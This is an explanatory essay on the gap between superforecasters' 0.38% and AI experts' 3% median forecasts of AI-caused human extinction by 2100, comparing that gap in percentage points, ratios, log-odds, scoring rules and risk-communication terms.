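# How large is the gap between superforecasters and AI experts on the risk of human extinction from AI?

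## Where do the figures of 0.4% and 3% come from?

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and AI experts how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate forecasts on short-term questions, mostly in geopolitics and economics. The median superforecaster put the probability at 0.38%, which rounds to 0.4%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%.

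It is hard to say whether 0.38% and 3% are close together. They are less than three percentage points apart, and a person who believes either one expects humanity to survive AI this century. But 3% is also about eight times 0.38%. If a city learned that the dam upstream was eight times as likely to burst as its engineers had thought, few people there would call the two estimates nearly the same. Before measuring the gap, it helps to know who gave the answers and what they were asked.

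### Probability, odds and the median

For a one-off event like extinction, a probability expresses how strongly a person expects the event. A risk of 3% is 30 chances in 1,000, and a risk of 0.38% is about 4 in 1,000. When a good forecaster gives a 3% chance to many different everyday events, about 3 in 100 of them happen. Observers can check a forecaster's record this way for everyday events, but not for human extinction.

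The same probabilities can be expressed as odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. So 3% is odds of 3 to 97, or about 1 to 32, and 0.38% is odds of about 1 to 262. With risks this small, odds and probability are nearly the same number (0.031 against 0.030 for the AI experts), but the gap widens as the probability rises. A probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and 90% is odds of 9 to 1. Statisticians often use the logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds.

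The median is the middle answer when a group's answers are ranked from lowest to highest. If five forecasters answer 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.4%, 5% and 30%, the median is 0.4%, while the average is 7.1%, mostly because of the 30% answer. Answers about extinction tend to follow a similar pattern, with many tiny numbers and a few very large ones, which is a good reason to report medians.

In the tournament's data, 88 superforecasters answered the question about AI, so their median of 0.38% is midway between the 44th and 45th answers in order of size. The group never agreed on that figure, and no single argument leads to it. If the ten most worried superforecasters had all doubled their estimates, the median would not have changed. Converting every answer into odds would keep the same answers in the middle, because their order would stay the same. The average of the odds, however, generally differs from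 the odds implied by the average probability.

### Who took part

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022. Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and a research director at the institute, described its design to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *#200*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours Podcast. Karger planned the tournament with the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose earlier tournaments had identified the superforecasters by scoring them on questions such as who would win a foreign election or what the price of gold would be. They had found individual guesses about extinction in books, articles and blogs, but no systematic survey of what many people thought.

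To find experts, the organisers wrote to people in universities, industry and think tanks who had worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks or climate change, and asked their own contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied. According to a footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's full report, which a reader quotes beneath the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, two analysts independently classified each applicant by publications and work history. Where they disagreed, a third person decided after a group discussion. In the XPT, an "AI expert" is someone classified under AI in this way.

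The organisers recruited more AI specialists than, say, climate specialists because more of the questions concerned AI, but only 29 AI experts appear in the data for the extinction question. The 3% figure is the median of their answers, the fifteenth when ranked from lowest to highest. If the organisers had found six more experts who all put the risk at one in a thousand, the median would have moved three places down that ranking.

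The 29 also came from what Karger called a convenience sample, made up of experts who were interested in spending four months on forecasts about the end of the world. About 42% of all the experts, and 9% of the superforecasters, said they had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and includes many people who worry about AI. That might push the expert figure up. Karger thought selection could also push it down, since the most alarmed experts may have preferred to spend their time reducing the risks. Three superforecasters told Karger they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the danger, so the most dismissive superforecasters may be missing too. It is safest to read 3% as the middle view of this group of AI specialists, not of AI researchers in general.

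Published counts of the two groups differ. Bridget Williams, in a summary written with the Forecasting Research Institute, divides the 169 participants into 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Another of the institute's posts does the same, but the institute reverses the numbers in some of its posts about AI. The first count must be right, because 88 superforecasters answered the AI question. It also fits the dropout rates that a reader of the announcement cites, 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts, which would leave about 72 and 39 people at the end.

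### Four months of argument

The tournament had four stages. First, each participant made forecasts alone. The organisers then formed separate teams of superforecasters and of experts, with the expert teams drawn from all the fields, and asked everyone to revise their forecasts. In the third stage, they merged these into mixed teams so that the two groups had to deal with each other. Finally, each team read other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Participants wrote down their reasons at every stage, and by the end they had produced more than five million words.

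Teammates voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes. The institute also set money aside to pay bonuses in 2024 and 2030 for forecasts on questions that would have an answer within a few years. These bonuses were to be based on a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters do best, on average, by stating the probability they really believe.

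That method fails for 2100, because a small payment so far off motivates nobody and could not be collected if humanity were extinct. For the long-run questions, the institute therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other people's forecasts. Each participant gave a personal estimate and predicted what the superforecasters and the experts in that field would each say, but only the two predictions earned money.

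Reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting another group's answers, makes sense if that group is well informed. Someone guessing what a random passer-by thinks about an obscure question might just say 50%, but someone guessing the view of accurate forecasters has to think about what careful people would conclude from the evidence. Karger described an experiment in which researchers divided 1,500 members of the public into three equal groups and gave them short-run questions. One group had no incentive, one earned money for accuracy, and one earned money for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two paid groups did about equally well, and both did better than the unpaid one. Reciprocal scoring can therefore improve forecasts over short periods, but whether it does so over 78 years is unknown.

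The 0.38% and the 3% come from the personal estimates, which people gave after months of reading and argument, but nobody was paid for being accurate.

### What counts as extinction

Karger recalled that the organisers spent about six months on definitions, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" for anything from annoyance to the death of everyone. The headline figures come from a question about the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or cut the world's population to below 5,000, by 2030, 2050 and 2100. A separate question covered catastrophe, which in the XPT meant that more than a tenth of all living people would die within five years.

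The threshold of 5,000 is very demanding, since it means that fewer than one in a million of the roughly eight billion people alive would survive. Several teams pointed out in their written reasons that isolated peoples who need nothing from the wider world may alone number around ten thousand, so an AI would have to go looking for them. The definition also leaves out some futures that many people would regard as the end of everything that matters. If AI systems took permanent control and kept a million humans alive, that would not count as extinction. A forecaster could therefore answer 0.38% and still be quite frightened of AI.

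People sometimes confuse these figures with the institute's medians for extinction from any cause, which were 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts of every kind.

### Old forecasts, and few changed minds

Participants stopped updating their forecasts on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and some of what they believed about AI has since turned out wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compared the forecasts with events after 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome that superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts an 8.6% chance. Across all the resolved questions, which also covered subjects such as renewable energy and nuclear weapons,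 the two groups were about equally accurate. People with better short-run scores held no distinctive view of the long-run risks, so these results give little reason to raise or lower either headline figure.

The organisers had hoped that the months of debate would bring the two sides together, but they mostly did not. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that few minds changed, even among the most active participants. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the version of the study published in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, likewise concludes that neither side materially changed the other's views.

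It is less clear how far this counts against persuasion in general. Karger, who followed the discussions as they happened, told Rodriguez and Harris that some were excellent and some resembled two ten-year-olds arguing about something they did not understand. In one kind of exchange, an expert would cite the risk estimates in *The Precipice*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, a superforecaster would reply that these were one philosopher's opinions and not evidence, and the discussion would stall. Some participants later complained about the format, in which they typed comments to a dozen mostly anonymous teammates and, one recalled, often waited more than a week for a reply.

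The forecasts for AI still moved somewhat. In the first stage, before participants had talked to each other, the median AI expert put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.5%. By the end, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The experts' median had halved, which seems to conflict with the claim that few people changed their minds.

Both can be true, because a median depends only on the answers near the middle. In a group of about thirty, a few people who revise their estimates or drop out can shift it a long way while most of the others keep theirs. About half of the experts dropped out, which Karger considered a big problem for measuring changes of mind, though a smaller one for the final figures. The change passes a conventional test of statistical significance, but only if the forecasts are treated as independent, which is doubtful for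 people who had spent months in the same teams. News during those months may also have influenced the experts. Karger put little weight on the result.

Whether the two sides moved closer also depends on how one measures the gap. In percentage points, it shrank by more than half, from 5.5 to 2.6. The ratio fell from 12 to about 8. Karger rounded both ratios to a factor of ten and remarked that anyone who cares only about ratios would see little convergence.

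## How big is the difference on each scale?

The size of the gap at the end of the tournament also depends on the scale. The arithmetic below compares only the two medians, 0.0038 and 0.03, and ignores the spread of opinion around each.

Out of 10,000 worlds that matched ours in everything people knew in 2022, AI would cause human extinction by 2100 in about 38 if the median superforecaster is right, and in about 300 if the median AI expert is right.

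### Subtracting and dividing

The simplest comparison is a subtraction:

3% − 0.38% = 2.62 percentage points

In the picture, the difference is 262 copies out of 10,000. The other 9,738 can have the same outcome under both figures, with 38 ending in extinction and 9,700 surviving.

Dividing gives the risk ratio:

3% ÷ 0.38% = 7.9

A newspaper could truthfully report the same pair as a risk "690% higher", since 7.9 times as much is 6.9 times more.

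The ratio is very sensitive to the smaller number. Using the superforecasters' first-stage median of 0.5% instead of 0.38% lowers the ratio from 7.9 to 6, but shrinks the difference only from 2.62 percentage points to 2.5. Even rounding 0.38% to 0.4% lowers the ratio to 7.5.

Medical statisticians have argued for decades about which of these to report. *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of drugs for high blood pressure, which cut the risk of a stroke within five years to about 0.6 times its level without treatment. The ratio was the same for moderate-risk patients, about 20% of whom would have had a stroke without the drugs, and mild-risk patients, 1.5% of whom would have. But the drugs lowered the risk by 8 percentage points in the moderate-risk group and by 0.6 points in the mild-risk group. Doctors therefore had to treat 13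 moderate-risk patients to prevent one stroke, compared with 167 mild-risk patients.

A ratio of 7.9 likewise doesn't determine the gap in percentage points. The ratio between 0.38% and 3% is 7.9, and the gap is about 2.6 points. The same ratio gives a gap of about 0.026 points between 0.0038% and 0.03%, and 69 points between 10% and 79%.

### Counting extinction or counting survival

Both groups could have answered the opposite question, about the chance that AI does not cause extinction by 2100. Someone who gives extinction 3% gives this outcome 97%, and someone who gives extinction 0.38% gives it 99.62%. (People could still die out from some other cause, but "survival" is a convenient word for it.) The ratio is now:

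97% ÷ 99.62% = 0.974

The AI expert thinks extinction is 7.9 times as likely as the superforecaster does, and survival 0.974 times as likely. Both ratios come from the same pair of forecasts, but the gap looks large when we compare the chances of extinction and very small when we compare the chances of survival.

Mindel Sheps, a Canadian physician and biostatistician, raised this problem in a 1958 paper, where she asked whether to count the living or the dead. Huitfeldt (2022) explains in *Mindel C. Sheps* that her answer depends on what the treatment does. A vaccine acts on people who would otherwise have caught the disease, so it makes sense to ask what fraction of those cases it prevents. Smoking acts on people who would otherwise have lived, so it makes sense to ask what fraction of them it kills. *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (2021), which borrows her title, supports this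 with a causal model in which the survival ratio stays the same across populations when a treatment raises the risk.

Sheps's rule gives no reason to prefer either ratio here. Her argument is about things that cause harm, and forecasting a 3% risk of extinction instead of 0.38% does not make anyone less safe. The rule would favour 0.974 only if it were applied mechanically, on the grounds that extinction is a harm. A writer who reports only one of the ratios is making a choice that readers cannot see.

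Subtraction and the odds ratio do not have this problem. The difference is 2.62 percentage points for extinction and minus 2.62 for survival.

### Odds and log-odds

The odds of extinction, and the ratio between them, are:

AI experts: 0.03 ÷ 0.97 = 0.0309

Superforecasters: 0.0038 ÷ 0.9962 = 0.00381

Odds ratio: 0.0309 ÷ 0.00381 = 8.1

The odds ratio is 8.1, slightly more than the risk ratio of 7.9, because it equals the risk ratio divided by the survival ratio of 0.974. The odds of survival are about 32 to 1 for the AI experts and 262 to 1 for the superforecasters, a ratio of 0.123, which is 1 divided by 8.1. Colnet and colleagues note that swapping the event for its opposite only inverts the odds ratio.

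Taking the natural logarithm makes the symmetry exact:

AI experts: ln(0.0309) = −3.48

Superforecasters: ln(0.00381) = −5.57

Gap: −3.48 − (−5.57) = 2.09

For survival the log-odds are 3.48 and 5.57, and the gap is again 2.09 with its sign reversed.

An increase of 2.09 units of log-odds multiplies the odds by 8.1. It would raise a 50% chance to 89%, or a 10% chance to 47%. On this scale, the AI expert and the superforecaster are as far apart as two people who give an election candidate a 50% and an 89% chance of winning.

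The gap between the two medians looks small in percentage points. Adding the same 2.62 points to 50% gives 52.6%, a difference most people would ignore in an election forecast. That increase is 0.105 in log-odds, a twentieth of the log-odds gap between the medians.

The risk ratio of 7.9 cannot be applied to a probability of 50%, since the result would be 395%. Percentage-point differences have a similar problem near the ends of the scale, where a forecast 2.62 points below the median superforecaster's would be a negative probability. Log-odds have no such limits, because they run from minus infinity, for an event that is certain not to happen, to plus infinity, for one that is certain to happen.

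### What the log-odds gap means as evidence

There is a better reason to take log-odds seriously than the lack of walls. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is a single multiplication when one writes it in odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × Bayes factor

The Bayes factor is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the log Bayes factors of independent pieces of evidence can be added. In *Weight of Evidence*, the statistician I. J. Good credits the idea to Alan Turing, who used it for codebreaking in 1941.

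Suppose someone puts the risk of extinction this century at 0.38% and then learns of a warning sign. In this hypothetical, the sign appears in 80% of centuries that end in extinction and 10% of those that don't. Out of 10,000 such centuries, 38 would end in extinction, and about 30 of those would have the sign. Of the other 9,962, about 996 would also have it. The sign would therefore appear in about 1,026 centuries, of which 30 end in extinction, so the person's estimate would rise to about 3%.

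Suppose a person who holds the superforecasters' median forecast sees a warning sign that is eight times as likely in a century when AI causes human extinction as in one when it doesn't. Seeing it would raise their forecast to the AI experts' median. Extinction still wouldn't follow in 97% of the cases where the sign appeared, which is normal for good evidence of something rare.

Three independent signs, each twice as likely if humans go extinct this century as if they don't, would raise a forecast of 0.38% to 0.76%, then to 1.5%, then to 3%. A factor of two is one "bit" of evidence, so the gap is about three bits. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, part of an online collection of mathematical explanations, emphasises that a bit changes a person's log-odds by the same amount however confident they were at the start.

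Good's own example was a die that is either fair or loaded to show a six one time in three. A six is twice as likely from the loaded die, so each six is worth one bit. The distance between 0.38% and 3% is therefore the distance that a gambler's suspicion travels after three sixes in a row, with no other rolls in between. (Any other number counts slightly in the die's favour, with a factor of four-fifths.)

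Turing's codebreakers used a smaller unit, the deciban. Ten decibans multiply the odds by ten. I. J. Good thought one deciban was about the smallest weight of evidence that human judgement can notice. The gap between the medians is nine decibans, while the step from 50% to 52.6% is less than half a deciban.

Good also explained why differences in probability make a poor measure of evidence. Moving from 50% to 75% and moving from 75% to 100% are both shifts of 25 points, but ordinary evidence can produce the first, while only a proof could produce the second. Adding 25 points to 90% gives 115%, which is impossible. He had the same objection to ratios of probabilities.

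*Statistical inference optimized with respect to the observed sample* (2010) includes a grading in which 3 to 5 bits correspond to what the statistician Richard Royall called "fairly strong evidence". The gap of 3.02 bits is barely within that range, and it falls to 2.9 bits, below the range, if the superforecasters' median is rounded to 0.4%, so the label is less reliable than the number. The gap measures how much evidence it would take to move someone who accepts Bayes' rule from one position to the other. It does not imply that the AI experts had seen three bits of evidence that the superforecasters had missed.

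### The yearly risk

Seventy-eight years is a long time, and people are more used to hearing about the risk of dying in the next year. If the risk of extinction were the same every year, call it r, then the chance of getting through all 78 years would be (1 − r) multiplied by itself 78 times:

AI experts: (1 − r)⁷⁸ = 0.97, so r = 0.00039, or about 1 in 2,560

Superforecasters: (1 − r)⁷⁸ = 0.9962, so r = 0.000049, or about 1 in 20,500

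The ratio of the yearly risks is 8.0, between the risk ratio and the odds ratio, and the difference is 0.034 percentage points a year. Dividing each probability by 78 gives almost the same yearly risks, because the probabilities are so small.

The chance of tossing eleven heads in a row is 1 in 2,048, and the chance of tossing fourteen in a row is 1 in 16,384. The two yearly risks are each a little smaller than the corresponding chance. The runs differ by three tosses, which corresponds to the three-bit difference between the risks.

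The constant rate is only an assumption for the conversion. Both groups thought the risk before 2030 was much smaller than an equal share of the total, so the median AI expert did not believe the risk in 2023 was 1 in 2,560.

### How little the outcome would reveal

Unlike on most questions, the eventual outcome here would show very little about which group's forecast was closer. Scoring rules, which turn a forecast and an outcome into a number, can measure how little. Weather forecasters have long used the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A lower score is better.

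If AI has not caused extinction by 2100, the scores are:

AI experts: 0.03² = 0.0009

Superforecasters: 0.0038² = 0.000014

If extinction does not happen, the superforecasters' Brier score is better by 0.0009, on a scale where the worst possible score is 1. If it does happen, the AI experts' score is 0.97², or 0.941, and the superforecasters' is 0.9962², or 0.992. The AI experts' score is then better by about 0.05, though both are close to the worst possible.

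The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened, and higher is better. The difference between two forecasts on this score is therefore the logarithm of a ratio:

No extinction: ln(0.9962 ÷ 0.97) = 0.027 in favour of the superforecasters

Extinction: ln(0.03 ÷ 0.0038) = 2.07 in favour of the AI experts

These two numbers add up to 2.09, the gap in log-odds. The two Brier differences add up to 0.0524, twice the gap in percentage points. So choosing between the log score and the Brier score amounts to choosing between log-odds and percentage points.

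The choice can even decide which forecast looks better. In *The problem with the Brier score*, Jewson imagines an event that happens one time in ten and two forecasters, one who says 0% and one who says 25%. The first gets the better Brier score on average, because 0 is closer to 10 than 25 is, despite calling a fairly common event impossible. Under the logarithmic score, that forecaster gets minus infinity the first time the event occurs. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the logarithmic score for this reason to anyone who cares about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities.

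The two rules can also rank the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% differently. If the true risk is below 1.27%, the superforecasters' figure has the better expected score under both rules, and if it is above 1.69%, the AI experts' figure does. Between those values, 0.38% has the better expected Brier score and 3% has the better expected logarithmic score.

The logarithmic differences also show how far a neutral observer should move. Suppose that in 2022 an observer thought one of the two figures was exactly right and gave each an even chance. The hypotheses here are the two figures for the risk, rather than extinction and survival as in the warning sign example. If humanity reaches 2100, the evidence favours the lower figure by 0.9962 to 0.97, a Bayes factor of 1.027, and the observer should raise the probability of the superforecasters' figure from 50% to 50.7%. In Good's units,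 that is about a tenth of a deciban, which is far too small a change for a person to notice.

Extinction would be much stronger evidence. It would raise the observer's confidence in the AI experts' figure from 50% to 89%, but the observer would almost certainly not be alive to make that update.

### How many centuries would settle it?

One century provides little evidence about which figure is right, so how many would be enough? Suppose an observer could watch the copies of the century one at a time, and that they are independent and all have the same risk of extinction, either 3% or 0.38%. An observer who starts undecided and wants odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right figure needs evidence totalling ln(20), or 3.00, on the logarithmic scale.

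Suppose that 3% is right. In 3% of the copies, extinction occurs and adds 2.07 to the total for the right figure. In the other 97%, survival subtracts 0.0267. The average gain per copy is:

0.03 × 2.066 − 0.97 × 0.0267 = 0.036

Dividing 3.00 by 0.036 gives about 80 copies (83 without the rounding).

If 0.38% is right, the signs are the other way round:

0.9962 × 0.0267 − 0.0038 × 2.066 = 0.019

Dividing 3.00 by this gives about 160 copies of the forecast period. It takes longer because each period that passes without extinction adds only a little support for the lower figure. If none ended in extinction, 113 periods would be enough, or about 8,800 years in total.

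Statisticians call the average gain the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In *Beyond the Kullback–Leibler divergence*, Samandar, Martin Barandiaran and colleagues (2026), cosmologists with only one universe to observe, warn that an average over many repetitions does not show how often a single one will mislead. Some other cosmologists have treated an average of 1 as the threshold for telling two models apart. Samandar and colleagues find nothing special about that threshold, but the average gain from one century, 0.036 or 0.019, is far below it.

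Their warning matters here. Suppose that the risk is 3% and the observer watches 83 copies:

- In 8% of such runs there is no extinction at all, and the observer ends up favouring the wrong figure by 9 to 1.
- In 20% there is one extinction, which leaves the observer close to undecided.
- In 26% there are two, and the right figure leads by 7 to 1.
- In the remaining 46% there are three or more, and the right figure leads by at least 58 to 1.

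So fewer than half of runs reach 20 to 1, even though that is the average. The results are somewhat better if the lower figure, 0.38%, is correct. After 160 copies, the observer then favours it by 71 to 1 in 54% of runs and by 9 to 1 in another 33%. About 2% of runs point firmly to the wrong figure.

Earthquake forecasters face this problem in practice. In *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) compared two forecasts of the chance of an earthquake in each of 10,000 small cells of space and time, one of 1 in 1,000 and the other of 1 in 3,000. The confidence interval clearly favoured the higher forecast if there were more than 12 earthquakes and the lower one if there were fewer than 2. Any number from 2 to 12 was inconclusive. The expected number is 10 if the higher forecast is right and about 3 if the lower one is. Both fall within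 the inconclusive range, so even 10,000 observations would usually fail to separate two forecasts that differ by a factor of three.

The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives a much larger number. It describes two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. To be 95% sure that the better forecaster gets the better score, you would need about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic rule, or about a trillion with the Brier score.

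That is consistent with the figures of 80 and 160. In the essay, only one event in a hundred is rare enough for the flaw to matter, and the two forecasters are predicting different events, so luck on the other ninety-nine hides the difference. The observer of the copied centuries has a far easier task, because every observation bears directly on the question and the answer must be one of two numbers. Even this test, which is about the most favourable anyone could design, takes dozens of centuries that nobody will be able to watch.

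### All the conversions together

Every row of the table is based on the same two medians. Ratios in the last column are the AI experts' value divided by the superforecasters'.

| Scale | Superforecasters | AI experts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of extinction, by subtraction | 0.38% | 3% | 2.62 points |
| Probability of extinction, by division | 0.38% | 3% | ratio of 7.9 |
| Probability of survival, by division | 99.62% | 97% | ratio of 0.974 |
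| Odds of extinction | 0.00381 | 0.0309 | ratio of 8.1 |
| Log-odds of extinction | −5.57 | −3.48 | 2.09 (about 3 bits) |
| Constant yearly risk over 78 years | 1 in 20,500 | 1 in 2,560 | ratio of 8.0 |
| Brier score if there is no extinction | 0.000014 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
| Brier score if there is extinction | 0.992 | 0.941 | 0.05 |
| Logarithmic score if there is no extinction | −0.004 | −0.030 | 0.027 |
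| Logarithmic score if there is extinction | −5.57 | −3.51 | 2.07 |
| Independent events for average odds of 20 to 1, if this figure is right | about 160 | about 80 | |

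## Which scale gives a fair picture?

All of those conversions are correct, so the choice between them depends on what the number is for. The tournament's organisers left that choice to the reader. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the organisers published a lot of raw data partly for this reason, and that points and ratios suit different uses.

### What is at stake

The argument for percentage points rests on expected loss, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. About eight billion people were alive in 2022, so a 3% chance of losing all of them is an expected loss of 240 million lives, and a 0.38% chance is an expected loss of about 30 million. The difference of 2.62 percentage points amounts to about 210 million lives. Each percentage point adds 80 million, whether the risk goes from 1% to 2% or from 50% to 51%. Counting future generations would raise that number,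 but it would still be the same for every point. Subtracting one probability from the other therefore shows how much the expected loss depends on which group is right.

Another reason Karger gave for looking at percentage points is that a policy may aim to keep a risk below some level, such as 1% or 5%. But for such a policy, the medians themselves matter more than the distance between them. A regulator who tolerates a 5% risk could accept either median, while one who tolerates 1% could accept only the superforecasters'. If both medians were a point higher, they would still be 2.62 points apart, but the stricter regulator would reject both.

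Ratios are more useful for working out how much people should be willing to pay to reduce the risk. Suppose a safety programme would remove a tenth of the risk. It would save 24 million expected lives if the AI experts' median is right and 3 million if the superforecasters' is. If two people value lives equally, the one who accepts the experts' median should be willing to pay 7.9 times as much for the programme as the one who accepts the superforecasters'. This ratio is the same whatever share of the risk the programme removes.

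Karger used a similar argument to explain why a gap between 50% and 60% might matter less in a cost-benefit analysis than the gap between the two medians, 0.38% and 3%. The ten-point gap represents far more expected lives (800 million), but it may lead to fewer disagreements about which programmes are worthwhile. At 50% and 60%, removing a tenth of the risk saves 400 million or 480 million expected lives, so the two sides disagree only if the cost is equivalent to a number of lives between those figures. At 0.38% and 3%, they disagree if it is between 3 million and 24 million. That range is narrower in absolute terms, but its top is eight times its bottom. If the costs of real proposals vary by factors of ten or a hundred, many more of them will probably fall in this range than in the first. In that case, the ratio indicates how often the two sides will disagree, while the gap in percentage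 points indicates how much they could lose by being wrong.

All this assumes that the programme removes a share of the risk. If it instead removed a fixed tenth of a percentage point, both sides would expect it to save eight million lives and should pay the same for it. *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation* reports that relative measures of a treatment's effect are on average more consistent than absolute ones. That gives medical researchers some evidence for thinking in shares, but nobody has comparable data on efforts to prevent extinction.

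### How far apart the beliefs are

The defenders of log-odds have the better case when the question is how strongly two people disagree, which has little to do with lives or money. On that scale, the same evidence moves everyone by the same amount, and counting survival instead of extinction changes only the sign. Log-odds also distinguish between small probabilities. On a chart marked from 0% to 100%, one chance in a thousand and one in a million would both look like zero. In log-odds they are 6.9 units apart, more than three times the gap between the medians, and moving from one to the other would take about ten bits of evidence.

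People's own sense of probability has some of the same shape. *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy*, a study of how number skills affect probability judgements, notes that the step from 0.99 to 1 feels larger than the step from 0.50 to 0.51. Zhang and Maloney, in a 2012 review, described such distortions with a straight line in log-odds, which *Dissecting Bayes* gives as:

log-odds of the judged probability = γ × log-odds of the true probability + (1 − γ) × log-odds of p₀

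Here p₀ is the probability that a person judges correctly, and γ is the slope. If γ is less than 1, the person overestimates probabilities below p₀ and underestimates those above it. That was the usual pattern in *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty*, where 22 people watched sequences of displays and reported a relative frequency from the last display in each sequence. A few had the opposite distortion.

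The fact that people see probability this way does not make log-odds the right scale for policy, but it does mean the forecasts themselves may be distorted. Suppose, for illustration, that both groups have a slope of 0.6 and judge 50% correctly. The AI experts' stated 3% would then reflect an undistorted belief of about 0.30%, and the superforecasters' 0.38% would reflect one of about 0.0093%. The gap would shrink from 2.62 percentage points to 0.29, while the ratio would grow from 7.9 to about 33.

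Log-odds work worst at the very bottom of the scale, where answers are least reliable. If someone believes the risk is one in a million but types 0, their answer is infinitely far from their belief on this scale. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, written with the Forecasting Research Institute, Morris (2023) describes a long-known instability in tiny estimates: people mostly ignore very unlikely events, but give them too much weight when a questioner draws attention to them. If forecasters cannot tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, the 6.9 units between those answers mean very little. Morris notes that some advocates of the precautionary principle would respond by treating the lower forecast as if it were the higher one.

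There is better evidence that forecasters can make fine distinctions among ordinary probabilities. In a study of geopolitical forecasts reported by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found that forecasts became less accurate when numbers were replaced with words or with a scale of too few categories. Jeffrey Friedman, a co-author, said that precision helped especially with very rare events such as mass atrocities. This is a reason to treat 0.38% and 3% as different forecasts rather than two ways of writing "unlikely", although the researchers could check the forecasts they studied against what happened.

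### Pairs that mislead

Each scale is misleading for some pairs of forecasts. The last column below is the difference in expected deaths in a population of eight billion.

| Pair of forecasts | Point gap | Ratio | Log-odds gap | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% and 3% | 2.62 | 7.9 | 2.09 | 210 million |
| 0.0001% and 0.001% | 0.0009 | 10 | 2.30 | 72,000 |
| 50% and 53% | 3 | 1.06 | 0.12 | 240 million |
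| 97% and 99.62% | 2.62 | 1.03 | 2.09 | 210 million |

Forecasts of one in a million and one in 100,000 are further apart than the two medians, both as a ratio and in log-odds. But they differ by only about 72,000 expected deaths, roughly 2,900 times less than the medians do. A person who heard only that one forecaster saw "ten times the risk" would think this was the more serious dispute. That many lives are worth a good deal of effort, but a government facing both disputes should spend its time on the one between the medians.

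Subtraction can mislead as a measure of disagreement. If one person puts the risk at 50% and another at 53%, the gap between them is slightly larger than the one between the medians, yet they would disagree very little. Subtraction does measure the stakes correctly, because a difference of three percentage points still means 240 million expected deaths.

The last pair swaps the headline pair's chances of extinction and survival, so both people think extinction is almost certain. The ratio of their extinction chances, 1.03, makes their disagreement look smaller than it is, just as the ratio of survival chances did for the medians.

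### How people read small risks

Most readers will never calculate a log-odds gap, so it also matters how they interpret simpler numbers. Health researchers have studied this for decades, mainly by describing the same change in risk in relative terms ("cuts the risk by half") and absolute terms ("from 2% to 1%").

People usually respond very differently to relative and absolute figures. *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks* (Farmer, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 57% of patients would choose a medicine when they read its benefit in relative terms, but only 15% when they read it in absolute terms. In another study it cites, 94% of doctors called a drug effective when the reduction in deaths was given in relative terms, compared with 68% when it was given as two percentage points.

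Small risks that double are closer to the case of AI. In *Treatment decision-making and the form of risk communication*, people decided whether to recommend a medication that doubled the risk of breast cancer. When they saw only the relative increase, the share in favour fell by more than two-thirds. It fell less when they saw the absolute figures, in which the doubled risk was still very small. Stone, Yates and Parker (1994) also compared absolute and relative expressions in *Risk Communication*. They and other researchers have suggested that people have trouble reasoning about low-probability risks at all.

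Doctors can also answer differently when a benefit is described in terms of survival. *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well* asked general practitioners, who were presumably used to reading about risks, to imagine being a 55-year-old woman who could take medication. Of those told that it would halve her ten-year risk of a cardiovascular death, 68% would take it. Of those told that it would raise her chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%, which is the same benefit, 18% would.

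Farmer and colleagues tested the difference outside the laboratory by working with the BBC to publish two versions of a real news story about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment. One version gave a 50% lower risk for people who ate more than two portions of mushrooms a week. The other gave the rates of diagnosis, roughly 9 in 100 for those people and 19 in 100 for people who ate less than one portion. Afterwards 1,093 readers completed a survey. Readers who had seen only the 50% figure had to guess the rates. Their median guesses, 9 and 17 in 100, were close to the actual rates, but individual guesses had a median error of 6 in 100 for the lower rate and 11 in 100 for the higher one. Readers who had seen the actual rates only had to recall them, and their median error was zero. The additional numbers did not affect how interesting or clear readers found the story.

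A crowd can estimate a missing baseline fairly well for memory problems in old age, which most people have seen. But if a headline reported only that AI experts put the risk of human extinction from AI at eight times the superforecasters' figure, each reader would have to guess that figure with no experience to draw on.

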